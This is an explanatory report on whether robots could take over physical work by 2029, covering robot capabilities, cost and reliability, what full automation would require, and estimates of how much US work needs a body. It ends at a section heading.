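# Could robots remove the physical limits on AI by 2029, and what would full automation need?

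## What the question asks and what to know first

Artificial intelligence (AI) does most of its work inside computers. AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, can complete software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. But much of the economy depends on work that requires hands or physical presence, such as lifting a patient, wiring a building or cleaning up after a meal. Robots might do this work, but they lag well behind AI agents. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, surveyed robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI and found no robot that could clean a whole kitchen. In the most complete dishwasher demonstration, the robot loaded plates and glasses but no forks or knives.

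The physical limit on AI is the economic work that AI cannot do because it requires a body. In forecasts of explosive economic growth from AI, robots usually remove this limit soon after AI becomes powerful enough. The Inference Magazine essay *And then we get the robots* objects that none of these forecasts specifies exactly what has to be solved. A claim about robots and 2029 has the same weakness unless it specifies what the robots would have to do and by when.

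### Moravec's paradox

Robots have long lagged behind AI software, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox: tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. In 1988 the computer scientist Hans Moravec observed that computers already did well at mathematics, chess and IQ tests but lacked "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility" (quoted in *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*). Popular Science's *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks* uses chess as an example. Software can beat the best human players, but getting a robot to pick one chess piece out of a cluttered pile takes a feat of engineering.

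*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, a start-up that builds AI models for robots, begins its explanation of the paradox with evolution. Human ancestors handled objects every day and almost never did calculus, so people use their hands with great skill and no sense of effort. They also cannot explain how they do it. A violinist's instructions give a beginner little more than a starting point, and a programmer who tries to write down the motion of scrubbing a pan has the same trouble. Learning from text does not solve this, because nobody posts instructions for moving an arm across a greasy pan. On this account, the paradox is mostly a shortage of data and should weaken as people record more physical behaviour.

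That reading is plausible, but it comes from a company whose business depends on it. Lambert (2023) pointed out in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?* that the paradox is based on observation, not theory. It therefore gives no timeline for robots catching up. People who cite it to show that robots cannot catch up by 2029 are extrapolating from past results, as are people who expect data to improve robots the way it improved language models.

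The paradox is also a poor guide to which physical task machines will master next. The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a set of everyday challenges for robots, such as turning a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter, and expected several of them to need a sense of touch. Within months, Physical Intelligence produced first solutions to many of them using cameras alone, though the robots still failed about half the time. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" what such simple equipment could do.

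Manipulation, which means handling, moving or assembling objects, is harder for robots than moving through space. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. When a robot touches an object, it also has to apply the right forces. A robot running a half marathon is therefore weak evidence that a robot could cook.

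### Scripted, teleoperated and autonomous robots

The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's main statistical body, defines a robot as a motor-driven mechanism, programmable in two or more axes, that moves within its environment to perform tasks with a degree of autonomy. VerWey (2026), in *Physical AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that the federation leaves out drones and self-driving cars. Rivière and Denain include both, so robot totals from different sources may not cover the same machines. Any such total is also poor evidence of what the machines can do without a person or a script.

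A scripted robot repeats movements that an engineer programmed. A welding arm in a car plant, for example, welds the same joint on thousands of frames and needs each frame to arrive in the same place. Amazon has more than a million robotic units in its facilities, and Rivière and Denain describe most of them as having limited autonomy.

In teleoperation, a person steers the robot from a distance. Some home robots that companies now sell or rent work this way at least part of the time. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, reports that a home robot called Neo attempts laundry and other chores while a person in a virtual-reality headset controls it. De La Cruz (2026), in *Present-Day Developments*, describes a customer in San Francisco who tried a humanoid housekeeper, also steered by a human operator, at $30 an hour and thought it did a solid job.

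An autonomous robot perceives its surroundings, decides what to do and acts without a human operator or a fixed script. Only autonomous robots remove the physical limit on AI. A teleoperated housekeeping robot still needs a person to work every hour it runs, though that person can be in another room or country, which may change the wage.

Many robots work partly on their own and partly with human help. Loki Robotics runs cleaning robots on campuses and in offices for eight-hour shifts, and says that many unusual situations still required teleoperation. Amazon's Vulcan, a warehouse arm, requests human help on the rare occasions when it cannot handle an item. The useful measure is the minutes of human help a robot needs per hour of work, but makers seldom publish it. In an article on a home laundry robot, New Atlas reports that critics worry more widely that companies overstate autonomy for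 marketing or to attract investment.

A teleoperated demonstration can still show whether a robot's hardware is good enough for a task. If a person can clean a messy house by steering a robot, then its arms, grippers and cameras are good enough for that job, and what's missing is the software. A reader's comment on the Inference Magazine essay argues that since people learn to steer an unfamiliar robot in hours, a sufficiently capable AI should be able to do so too. This leaves open whether AI can do so by 2029, but it shows why the limits of robot bodies and robot software should be considered separately. Teleoperation also produces training data. Holson says a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers then train a model on the recordings.

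### Body types

Robots come in five main shapes. The table's information on the parts used in arms, wheeled robots and humanoids comes from VerWey, and most of the rest comes from Rivière and Denain.

| Body | Build | Power | Examples of present work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | Fixed base, usually 6–7 motors | Mains supply | Welding car frames, picking goods in warehouses |
| Wheeled | Platform with 2–4 drive motors | Battery, 10–20 hours | Carrying loads in warehouses and hospitals |
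| Four-legged | Legs suited to rough ground | Battery, two hours at best | Some food deliveries |
| Humanoid | Human proportions, 20–30 or more motors | Battery, typically 2–4 kWh | Plugging connectors into battery packs |
| Drone | Flies, or dives in the underwater version | Battery, around two hours at most | Deliveries, inspecting pipes and mine shafts |

More joints mean more parts that cost money and can fail. VerWey puts wheeled robots at $15,000–80,000, industrial arms at $20,000–150,000 and humanoids at $50,000–500,000. Some humanoids already sell for less. Rivière and Denain list one from the Chinese maker Unitree at $13,500 and Neo at $20,000.

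Humanoids get most of the publicity, and there is a case for them in homes, which have stairs, door handles and shelves at human height. But Rivière and Denain find that they are rarely the best shape for work in factories and warehouses. Many robots combine designs, such as a pair of arms on a wheeled base. So even if humanoid sales are disappointing in 2029, robots could still have taken over much physical work.

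### How software moves a robot

Older robots ran on programmed movements. Most of the recent progress in manipulation comes from robot foundation models, which engineers train on broad data and then adapt to many robot tasks. Suppose someone tells such a robot to fold a pile of towels. A common design then works in three layers:

1. A vision-language model, trained on images together with text, takes in the camera pictures and the instruction. It identifies the pile and selects the next small step, such as picking up the nearest towel by a corner.
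2. An action model takes that step, the newest pictures and the current position of every joint. Its output is a short run of movements: where each joint should be at each moment over roughly the next second.
3. A fast controller compares each joint's measured angle with its target and adjusts the current to the motor to close the gap, hundreds of times a second or more.

Then the cameras take new pictures and the cycle repeats. If the corner slips out of the gripper, the next pictures show it, and the action model can correct the robot's movements. A scripted robot without sensing would continue the folding motions even after dropping the corner.

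The layers run at different speeds because they do different amounts of computing. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, reported in 2025 that the vision-language part of its new Helix model ran 7 to 9 times a second and the action part 200 times. Engineers often combine the upper two layers into a single vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements.

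Moravec's paradox applies in the middle layer. Lambert argued in 2023 that a language model can give a robot basic reasoning about objects and directions, but not the motor voltages that carry out a movement. A later comparison by Physical Intelligence supports this. Its engineers adapted two models to Holson's challenges: their own robot foundation model and an ordinary vision-language model that had never trained on large amounts of robot data. On average, the robot foundation model succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through the tasks. The ordinary model completed none of them and got 9% of the way. The company ran this test itself, on its own robots, so the exact gap may not carry over to other machines, but the choice of tasks alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

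Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has tested how much a better upper layer helps by using frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, to supervise a VLA. Newer models were better at recognising when a proposed movement would fail. Even so, the supervised system did somewhat worse than the VLA on its own, except on tasks that the VLA could not do alone, where the strongest supervisors helped. Progress in general-purpose AI therefore improves robots unevenly, and a robot may still be unable to clean a kitchen that it can describe perfectly.

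### Three thresholds for the end of 2029

"By 2029" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. The later reading, 31 December 2029, gives robots more time, a little over three years from December 2026. The claim that robots will have removed the physical limit by then can mean three different things.

**Capability.** This threshold is met when a robot exists that can do most manual tasks, even if it is only one working prototype or a small family of them. "Most" refers to task coverage, the share of tasks, hours or wages that a technology could take over, and the answer may depend on which of these is counted. The robot must also be capable of transfer, which means handling objects and places that were not in its training data, such as an unfamiliar kitchen, without new training. Its reliability, the share of attempts or running time it completes without failure or human help, must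 be high enough for an employer to accept.

**Cost.** The robot does the work for less than a person would. Comparing hourly prices is misleading because robots are often slower than people. A fair comparison uses the human-equivalent hour, which is the time a robot needs to do what a person does in one hour. DeGeurin reports on a French towel-folding robot with 68% of a human worker's throughput, so it needs about one and a half hours (1 ÷ 0.68) to match one human hour. For the robot to cost less, its hourly cost, including supervision and repairs, would have to be below about two thirds of the worker's.

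The **share** claim is that robots actually do a large part of the physical work. This depends on how many robots factories can build and how fast businesses adopt them, so the claim can be false even if an excellent, cheap robot exists. Because "large" has no natural cut-off, anyone making the claim should name a number, such as a quarter of all manual hours, before looking at the evidence.

DYNA Robotics, a Californian start-up, supplies robots that fold towels and napkins for paying customers. These customers include the hotel chain Best Western, according to Faisal (2026) in *Napkin-Folding Robot Startup Dyna Robotics Eyes $3 Billion Valuation*. The basic machine is a pair of arms on a fixed stand. DYNA trains each system for one task or set of tasks, which keeps the expected price in the tens of thousands of dollars, while some rival robots cost hundreds of thousands (Fortune, 2025).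 Heise reports that the robots run for up to 16 hours a day.

The robot probably passes the cost threshold for this one task, since businesses pay for it and it covers two shifts. That doesn't quite prove it, because a young company can sell below cost while investors make up the difference, and DYNA was reportedly in talks in December 2026 to raise another $300 million.

The same robot fails the capability threshold by a wide margin. Rivière and Denain describe its commercial work as folding simple, uniform items. A mixed basket of family laundry would be much harder, and plumbing or nursing harder still. The robot also fails on share. In one three-month deployment, the company's technology folded over 200,000 towels for ten clients, which is only about 220 towels per client per day.

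DYNA is trying to widen the range of tasks its robots can do. ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) presents a newer, partly humanoid robot that, according to the company, can also load washers, chop vegetables and stock shelves. If customers confirm that one robot does all of this in their own kitchens and shops, that would be progress towards the capability threshold, while folding more towels would not.

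### Definitions of full automation

Full automation means that machines can do every economically valuable task better or more cheaply than people. It goes beyond the capability threshold by covering every task rather than most, and desk work as well as manual work. It doesn't specify how much of the work machines actually do. Machines could in principle be able to do everything while people still did most of the work, because nobody had built enough robots yet. Conversely, robots might cheaply do 60% of all manual hours, and full automation could still be far off because of the tasks in the remaining 40%. Inference Magazine similarly says that getting the best out of present-day robot bodies would make some useful tasks possible, but not all of them.

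Forecasters and companies use several similar-sounding definitions that differ on these points. The AI Impacts survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues have put to thousands of AI researchers, contains two. One question asks when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other asks when every occupation will be fully automatable in that sense. Both concern feasibility, not adoption, and both exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Respondents put the automation of all occupations many decades later than that of all tasks, even though occupations consist of tasks and the two dates should be close. Quoting one date without saying which question produced it can therefore shift the apparent expert view by decades.

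The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on the first general AI system that uses specific tests instead of broad wording. A single system has to pass a long conversational test against expert judges, score highly on exam questions and programming problems, and control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions. The robotic part makes the question relevant to physical work. Furniture assembly, a comparable job with larger parts, is in the lowest of Rivière and Denain's five grades, so the test is demanding, but it is also narrow. A robot could pass it slowly, at enormous expense, and without being able to change a bed, so the test only partly measures capability and doesn't measure cost or the share of physical work automated.

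OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't mention price or physical bodies, and it doesn't require that anyone use the systems. Because it requires outperforming humans only at "most" such work, a system without a body could meet the definition if more than half of all economically valuable work can be done without one, but not otherwise.

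## Counting the work that needs a body

Estimates of how much US work needs a body range from under a third to about two thirds, mostly because researchers count different things. Some count all work that people have to do on site, while others count only work that involves handling objects or people. They also differ in whether they measure tasks, hours, wages or whole jobs. A forecast that uses the wrong estimate can be off by a factor of two.

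### How O*NET becomes a percentage

Nearly all of these estimates start from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It groups about 55,000 job titles into roughly 900 occupations and breaks those down into more than 18,000 short task statements, according to *Estimating the Task Content of Work* (Bouquet, Bagnoli and Sheffi, 2025). Much of the data comes from surveys of workers, who mark whether each task is part of their job and, if so, how often they do it, on a seven-point scale from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more".

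A full estimate of task coverage then takes three steps:

1. Label every task. A task gets a 1 if it qualifies (for example, if it needs hands), a 0 if it doesn't, or something in between.
2. Estimate how each occupation divides its time among its tasks, and use those shares to average the labels.
3. Average across occupations, giving each one a weight for its total hours or total wages.

Some researchers leave out the second or third step, which amounts to treating all tasks or all occupations as equally large.

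The O*NET task list is partly out of date, which makes work look more physical than it is. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026), a George Washington University working paper, points out that O*NET still lists developing film as a task for photographers. O*NET also lists filing papers with court clerks as a task for paralegals, though many courts have replaced this with electronic filing.

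### Who or what does the labelling

Dingel and Neiman (2020) used fixed rules to classify whole occupations in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* They ruled out home working if workers' survey answers met any of 15 conditions, such as most respondents working outdoors every day or handling objects being very important to the job. The rules are easy to check but produce some odd results, such as classifying childcare workers as able to work from home. Dingel and Neiman also judged each occupation themselves, and agreed with each other in about 85% of cases. By their own judgments, 32% of jobs could be done from home, compared with 37% under the rules.

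More recent studies mostly use language models to classify tasks. In an analysis for Epoch AI, Barnett had OpenAI's GPT-4o label whether each O*NET task can be done remotely, and checked a small sample by hand. Microsoft researchers had GPT-5 label whether each of 18,796 tasks requires touching or moving objects or people. They report in *Working with AI* (2025) that the model agreed with two human annotators on 183 and 184 of 200 sample tasks, while the annotators agreed with each other on 181, so a language model seems about as reliable as a person on a simple question about touch.

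Grading a task's difficulty leaves more room for disagreement. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga had three language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, score tasks from 0 to 4 on cognitive complexity, physical difficulty and regulatory restriction. Where the scores differed, the researchers showed each model the reasoning of all three, had it score again and took the majority result. They ran the procedure three times on a sample of 420 tasks, and any two runs agreed on physical difficulty about 89% of the time. All three models could still make the same mistakes because they trained on similar text.

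How finely researchers divide the work can matter as much as who labels it. "Diagnose and repair heating systems" is a single O*NET task, but the diagnosis is mostly thinking and the repair is manual. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga therefore split tasks into their component activities, which gave them 23,850 items to score. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) measured how splitting tasks affects exposure scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a mean AI exposure score of 47.1 when it scored subtasks and 32.6 when it scored the same tasks whole. For GPT-5.6-luna, the gap was only two points.

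Two other estimates use different methods. The McKinsey Global Institute report *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025) compares the proficiency that work requires with what existing machines can do, including machines shown only in a laboratory. The MIT paper *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) takes existing GPT-4 labels and focuses on weighting them by time and pay.

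| Source | What qualifies | Result | Labels from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dingel and Neiman | Jobs that people could do entirely from home | 37% of jobs, 46% of wages | Rules applied to worker surveys |
| Epoch AI | Tasks that people could do remotely | 34% of tasks | GPT-4o |
| Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga | Work whose time AI could halve, with no cognitive, physical or regulatory barrier | 40.2% of hours | Three language models |
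| Yee and colleagues | Work that existing technology could automate | 57% of hours | McKinsey analysis, expert estimates |
| Bouquet and Sheffi | Work whose time software built on a language model could halve | 42% of employment, 52% of wages | GPT-4 |

This table mixes two kinds of claim. The George Washington University and MIT figures cover work that AI could help a person do in half the time or less, not work that machines could take over. The MIT figures also leave out the 15% of employment where a chatbot alone could halve the time. Adding that gives 57%, which matches McKinsey's number only by coincidence, because McKinsey's total includes robots.

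### Being there and using hands

If people can do 34% of tasks remotely, not all of the other 66% need dexterous robots, because much on-site work involves little or no handling. A security guard has to be in the building but mostly watches and walks. Dingel and Neiman's 15 conditions include working directly with the public and dealing with violent people, neither of which necessarily takes skilled hands.

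Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's physical scale separates the two. They class 48.9% of US working time as purely digital. Another 14.8% requires sensing the surroundings or moving through them, without handling particular objects. The remaining 36.3% involves handling:

- 16.2% in workspaces that an engineer could make fully predictable, such as a fixed station in a factory
- 19.5% in variable surroundings, such as a customer's boiler room
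- 0.6% in situations where even a five-second pause would cause failure

Nearly 30% of the time that isn't digital (14.8 ÷ 51.1) needs no handling. Robots are much better at moving through space than at manipulation, so this part should be easier to automate. Some of it may not need a robot. One author describes repairing household plumbing without a plumber by sending photographs to Claude and following its diagnosis, though the author still had to do the manual work.

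Yee and colleagues get a similar figure for physical work, 35% of US hours. Bouquet and Sheffi class about 28% of labour as manual, but they use a different definition and their sample leaves out some occupations. All three studies rely on O*NET, so they could share its errors, but about a third of paid hours is a reasonable working figure for the US. Counting tasks gives a higher figure. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), 43.9% of 17,893 tasks failed a test of whether software could do them without a body.

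Whether an AI without a body could meet OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work, depends on how the work is counted. McKinsey classes 65% of work hours as non-physical, so such a system could in principle qualify. The George Washington University count puts purely digital work at just under half. The difference is largely work that requires someone to be present, and a machine with cameras or wheels might be able to do some of it.

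Physical work makes up a smaller share of wages than of hours. Bouquet and Sheffi find that tasks which language models can't speed up much account for 43% of labour but only 34% of wages. Nearly two thirds of that labour is manual. If manual work has the same ratio of pay to time as these tasks overall, 35% of hours would be roughly 27% of wages. This conversion is rough, but it shows why calling physical work "a third of the economy" is imprecise.

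### How much of it robots could do

The McKinsey report has the most useful breakdown for judging robots because it separates them from software. It estimates that existing technology could do 57% of work hours, with AI agents accounting for 44 percentage points and robots for 13. Physical work makes up 35% of all hours, so existing robots could do about 37% of it and couldn't do the rest, which is 22% of all hours. Agents could do about 68% of non-physical work.

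Even 37% is a generous estimate of what working robots can do. The report uses "robots" for any machine that automates physical work, with or without AI. It counts a task if a machine has done it in a laboratory demonstration, and it ignores cost. On the other hand, the figure dates from November 2025 and uses the more cautious of two sets of expert estimates. The less cautious set raises the total for agents and robots together from 57% to 65%.

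For robots to do most physical work, measured in hours, the 13 points would have to rise to more than 17.5. The physical scale suggests why this gap is larger than it looks. Handling in predictable workspaces makes up only about 45% of all handling time (16.2 ÷ 36.3), so robots that mastered every such workspace and nothing else would do less than half of the handling. To pass the capability threshold on this measure, robots have to work in places that nobody has arranged for them, which is where transfer matters most. Someone who counts walking, watching and inspecting as "physical work" could declare the threshold passed much earlier, because those activities and predictable handling together make up about 61% of non-digital time.

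*How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) estimates what robots could automate if AI lets them generalise across tasks, objects and environments, and describes its results as an upper bound. It cites work by Legate-Yang and Massenkoff, also from 2026, that rates each physical O*NET task against robots demonstrated today. A gap between two such measures would show how much of the forecast depends on future progress.

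*AI's Job Prospects* (2026), from the stock index compiler MSCI, estimates that even the least exposed companies could automate almost 20% of their labour costs with AI that handles language, and almost 50% once AI can act in the physical world at scale. The extra 30 points are a share of these companies' labour costs, so they can't be added to McKinsey's share of national hours.

Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, estimates that robots could put up to 20% of US jobs at high risk over the next decade or two, according to eWeek's *Economists Warn*. The estimate counts whole jobs, though robots may be unable to do some tasks in high-risk jobs and able to do many in low-risk ones. It also covers a period that runs well past 2029, so it gives little evidence of how much would change by then.

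These totals don't show which physical work would be automated first. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) scored 19,000 tasks on features that Moravec's paradox suggests are important, including how much data exists and how much of the skill is hard to put into words. Maintenance, agriculture and construction scored as the least exposed to automation. If that is right, progress in warehouses and factories may not carry over quickly to the trades. But the index measures how well a task fits a theory, and Holson's experience with everyday robot challenges shows that such expectations can prove wrong within months.

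### One occupation counted four ways

A farm labour contractor recruits and manages crews of farm workers for growers. Bouquet and Sheffi use this job to illustrate their method. They convert survey answers into times per year, so "daily" becomes 260 and "hourly or more" becomes 2,080, then average over all workers, including those who never do the task. Each task's share of labour is its yearly count divided by the total for the job. The last column below gives simplified labels added for this report.

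| Task | Times a year | Share of labour | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervise contracted workers | 471 | 24% | Presence |
| Employ foremen to deal with workers | 354 | 18% | Phone or computer |
| Pay wages | 343 | 17% | Phone or computer |
| Provide food, water and sanitation | 287 | 15% | Handling |
| Recruit and hire workers | 246 | 13% | Phone or computer |
| Supply tools | 142 | 7% | Handling |
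| Direct and transport workers to sites | 116 | 6% | Driving |

**By task**, four of the seven need someone on site, or 57%. Only two of the seven, or 29%, involve much handling.

**By hour**, on-site work falls to 52% and handling to 22%, because the handling tasks come up less often than the average task.

**By wage**, the shares within this one job stay the same, because Bouquet and Sheffi divide pay in proportion to labour. The shares change when occupations with different pay are combined. Suppose the contractor earns $50,000 and an accountant who works the same hours, entirely at a computer, earns $100,000. On-site work is then 26% of their combined hours but only 17% of their combined wages.

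If we count whole jobs, 100% of the contractor's job is on-site because the contractor can't work entirely from home. But a robot that took over all the handling wouldn't replace any contractors.

The hourly figures assume that every occurrence of a task lasts equally long, because O*NET records how often people do a task but not how long it takes. Supervising a crew surely takes longer than paying someone. If each spell of supervision lasts four times as long as any other task, on-site work rises from 52% to 72% of the contractor's time, while handling falls from 22% to 13%. Bouquet and Sheffi tested a smaller change across many occupations, doubling the assumed length of all non-routine tasks. The original shares still explained 86% of the variation in the new ones. National totals are therefore probably more reliable than figures for any single job.

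Counting tasks as equal is a bigger error. In Bouquet and Sheffi's data, the top 10% of tasks account for 61% of all US labour covered, so a robot that mastered a thousand rare tasks could matter less than one that mastered stocking shelves. Barnett's 34% is a plain count of tasks and doesn't measure a share of hours or of the economy. Counting whole jobs also changes the result. In his analysis, only 13% of occupations have all five of their most important tasks labelled as remote, and 18% have all of their top three.

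Nursing is a more familiar example of the same problem. Dingel and Neiman find that people could do only 5% of healthcare practitioner jobs from home, and their method excludes an occupation if it meets a single condition, such as weekly exposure to infection. But nurses also document patient information and check for drug interactions, which software can help with. Yee and colleagues put registered nurses in a group of occupations where people would still do most of the work. Across that group, about half of all hours go to physical activity that current machines can't replicate, so a hospital could automate a good part of its nurses' hours and still need a nurse on every ward.

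Conversely, manual jobs can include tasks that aren't physical. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) includes a case in which a labelling model classifies one pest control task, documenting hours and activities, as having no physical component, although the rest of the job may involve crawling under houses. An occupation can therefore have some exposure to AI software even though the software can't do its main work.

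### Other countries and unpaid work

All the main estimates describe the United States. Applying them to the world would understate physical work, because poorer countries have fewer office jobs. Dingel and Neiman combined their US labels with employment data from other countries and found that people could do over 40% of jobs from home in Sweden and the United Kingdom, but under 25% in Mexico and Turkey.

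Even this correction is too small for some countries, because an occupation with the same name can involve different tasks. Dingel and Neiman's method gives 14% for Ghana and 21% for Laos, but Saltiel, using surveys of workers in those countries, found roughly 5% and 9%. The *Global Automation Atlas* estimates that the share of tasks exposed to automation ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. Anyone claiming that robots will soon do most of the world's physical work therefore needs evidence about farms, workshops and building sites in poor countries, where wages are also lower.

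These counts omit unpaid work. O*NET covers occupations, and Bouquet and Sheffi's wage data exclude even unpaid workers in family businesses, so an hour of cooking counts as physical work in a restaurant but not when a parent does it at home. This omission makes sense for a forecast of wages or employment, but less sense for full automation, which covers every economically valuable task, because households pay cleaners, cooks and childminders to do the same work.

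Counting unpaid work could greatly increase the physical share of all work. Suppose people do one hour of unpaid housework and care for every two hours of paid work, and 80% of the unpaid time involves handling things or people. If physical work is 35% of paid hours, it would then be 50% of all hours ((2 × 35 + 80) ÷ 3). These proportions are illustrative, but any realistic ones would raise the physical share. Counting unpaid work would also give more weight to kitchens, bathrooms and bedrooms, where objects are rarely in the same place twice.

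## Judging what robots can do now

A laboratory demonstration was enough for McKinsey to count a task as one that robots can do. An employer would want to know more before buying a robot:

1. How often does the robot succeed, and over how many attempts?
2. How fast is it compared with a person doing the same job?
3. How much human help does it get, including help before and after the part on video?
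4. Does it transfer to unfamiliar objects, rooms or robot bodies?

A robot can do well on three of these and still be useless for a given job. Makers rarely measure transfer, and Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume it unless a maker explicitly shows it.

### Why 99% may not be enough

Suppose loading a dishwasher takes 20 steps and every step has to work. A robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time finishes the job 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 95% per step, it finishes only 36% of the time. To finish 99 loads out of 100, it would need about 99.95% per step.

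This calculation assumes that one failed step ruins the job, but often it doesn't. If the robot notices a failure and gets one more try with the same chance of success, a 95% step becomes a 99.75% step, and the 20-step job succeeds 95% of the time. Noticing mistakes can therefore help more than making fewer of them. But a second try only helps if the first did no lasting damage, as when a robot drops a towel rather than burns an onion. And if the robot failed because it had never seen that type of drawer handle, it will probably fail again.

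Pace also matters. A warehouse robot that makes 600 picks an hour at 99% reliability fails six times an hour. If a worker needs two minutes to fix each failure, the robot takes up 12 minutes of that worker's time every hour, so one person can look after at most five robots. At 99.9% reliability, the same person could look after 50. Both numbers would be lower in practice because failures sometimes coincide, but much of the labour saved still depends on the last fraction of a percent of reliability.

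The same success rate means fewer failures per hour when a robot works more slowly. DYNA's towel-folding robot folded more than 850 napkins in a 24-hour run, with a 99.4% success rate. That is about 35 napkins an hour, with one bad fold roughly every five hours.

The number of attempts also limits what a success rate can prove. A robot with a true success rate of 86% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. Ruling out any rate below 99% with the same confidence takes about 300 successes in a row.

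### Epoch AI's 14 tasks

The most useful overview is still the survey that Rivière and Denain published in February 2026. They picked 14 tasks from industry, homes and navigation, and took the best robot for each, whatever its shape. They then put each task into one of five grades:

- *Early research stage*: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- *Significant limits in lab*: robots have shown individual skills, but with severe constraints.
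- *Validated in lab*: robots can do most of what the task requires, with reasonable reliability, in a controlled setting.
- *Pilot deployment*: robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or scope.
- *Production deployment*: robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value.

Two tasks reached production and two reached pilots. Three were validated in the lab, five had significant limits and two were at the early stage. The table summarizes the evidence.

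| Task | Grade | Reliability | Speed | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied warehouse items | Production | Over 99% | Close to human | Many objects, fixed workplace |
| Inspecting underwater | Production | Probably well above 99% | No comparison | Uncontrolled waters |
| Carrying a person through a building | Pilot | No direct measurement | Below walking pace | Mostly mapped buildings |
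| Delivering food | Pilot | High, no figure | About 7 km/h on wheels | Small zones in a few cities |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor | Validated | 95% | 4 times slower | None shown |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated | 75–95% on clothes, 99% on towels | 1.7 to over 10 times slower | New homes, new items |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated | Often fails on first try | Slow | New homes, new items |
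| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits | 100% on rigid plugs in the open | 27 seconds a plug | None shown |
| Inserting keys and other small objects | Significant limits | 52–83% | 3–5 times slower | None shown |
| Watering plants | Significant limits | Spills water | Up to 2 times slower | None shown |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | Parts of the job only | Dishes 40% slower | Some new homes |
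| Taking out the trash | Significant limits | Parts of the job only | About 10 times slower | None shown |
| Assembling furniture | Early | Places planks only | No figure | None shown |
| Cooking simple meals | Early | Unclear | 1.7–2.5 times slower | None shown |

All three navigation tasks had reached at least the pilot stage, but warehouse picking was the only one of the 11 object-handling tasks to do so. Handling objects makes up over a third of US working time, so this is the survey's most important result for the question about 2029.

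The tasks aren't weighted by hours or wages, and each had its own pass mark, so we can't conclude that robots could do two fourteenths of physical work. A robot was allowed ten times as long as a person to do laundry, but only four times as long to assemble furniture. The cooking test was especially hard because the robot also had to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations.

Rivière and Denain conclude that speed is not the main obstacle, partly because a robot can work 20 hours a day. This is convincing for homes, where it usually doesn't matter if the laundry takes all afternoon, but less so for workplaces. A robot working 20 hours can match a person's eight-hour shift only if it is no more than 2.5 times slower, and they estimate that the typical robot is three to ten times slower. The parcel-sorting robot in the table, which works at a quarter of human speed, would do about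 five hours of human work in a 20-hour day.

### Picking, folding, assembling and cooking

Robots can do warehouse picking because almost everything about the task suits them. Amazon's Vulcan arm takes items out of storage pods and stows them in compartments, and it can handle a bottle or a bag of sweets. Each pick is short and separate, so errors don't build up as they would in a 20-step task. Vulcan works in an area without people and barely moves from its spot. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads heavy boxes from containers, appears to be faster than a person, but an employee has to bring it to the right place first. The estimate that such robots are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%, comes from interviews with roboticists rather than published logs, and the failure rate at 99% is ten times the rate at 99.9%.

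Towel folding is harder because cloth changes shape whenever the robot touches it. In the 24-hour napkin run, DYNA's robot worked at about 60% of human speed without human intervention. In its three-month commercial deployment, 99% of the towels passed the quality check, so about 2,000 out of 200,000 failed.

These results depend on uniform items. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its robot took at least ten times as long as a person on the harder items, and about 20 times as long to turn a T-shirt the right way out and fold it. But one of the company's models folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home, so there is better evidence that robots can transfer laundry skills to new settings than there is for almost any other handling task. In February, neither company combined DYNA's reliability with Physical Intelligence's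 variety.

Furniture assembly shows how little robots can do when a job needs many different skills. Rivière and Denain's test was to assemble an IKEA dressing table that the robot had not trained on. In the closest attempt, a robot at Berkeley held planks in position while a person drove in the screws. The robot handled one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles to make it easier to grasp. Even if a robot had all the missing skills, small chances of failure at each step would add up. If the table took 60 steps and the robot completed each one correctly 99% of the time, it would finish the table only about 55% of the time.

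Robots are further from being able to cook than the many videos of them cooking suggest. They have made an omelette, a peanut butter sandwich and a pan of shrimp. One system, Zippy, grills meat for professional chefs at roughly 60% of human speed, which is already fast enough, but people peel and cut the ingredients first. As of February, no robot had made a whole pasta dish or salad, or learned a new recipe by building on skills it already had. Mistakes are also harder to recover from than they are with towels, because food keeps cooking while the robot tries again.

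The same skill can get a high or low grade depending on the setting. The Chinese battery maker CATL has humanoids that plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. But connecting cables inside a cramped PC case got the second-lowest grade. A factory can give the robot the same connector every time and enough room to move, whereas someone repairing an office computer has to work with whatever layout and space the case has.

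### How a demonstration misleads

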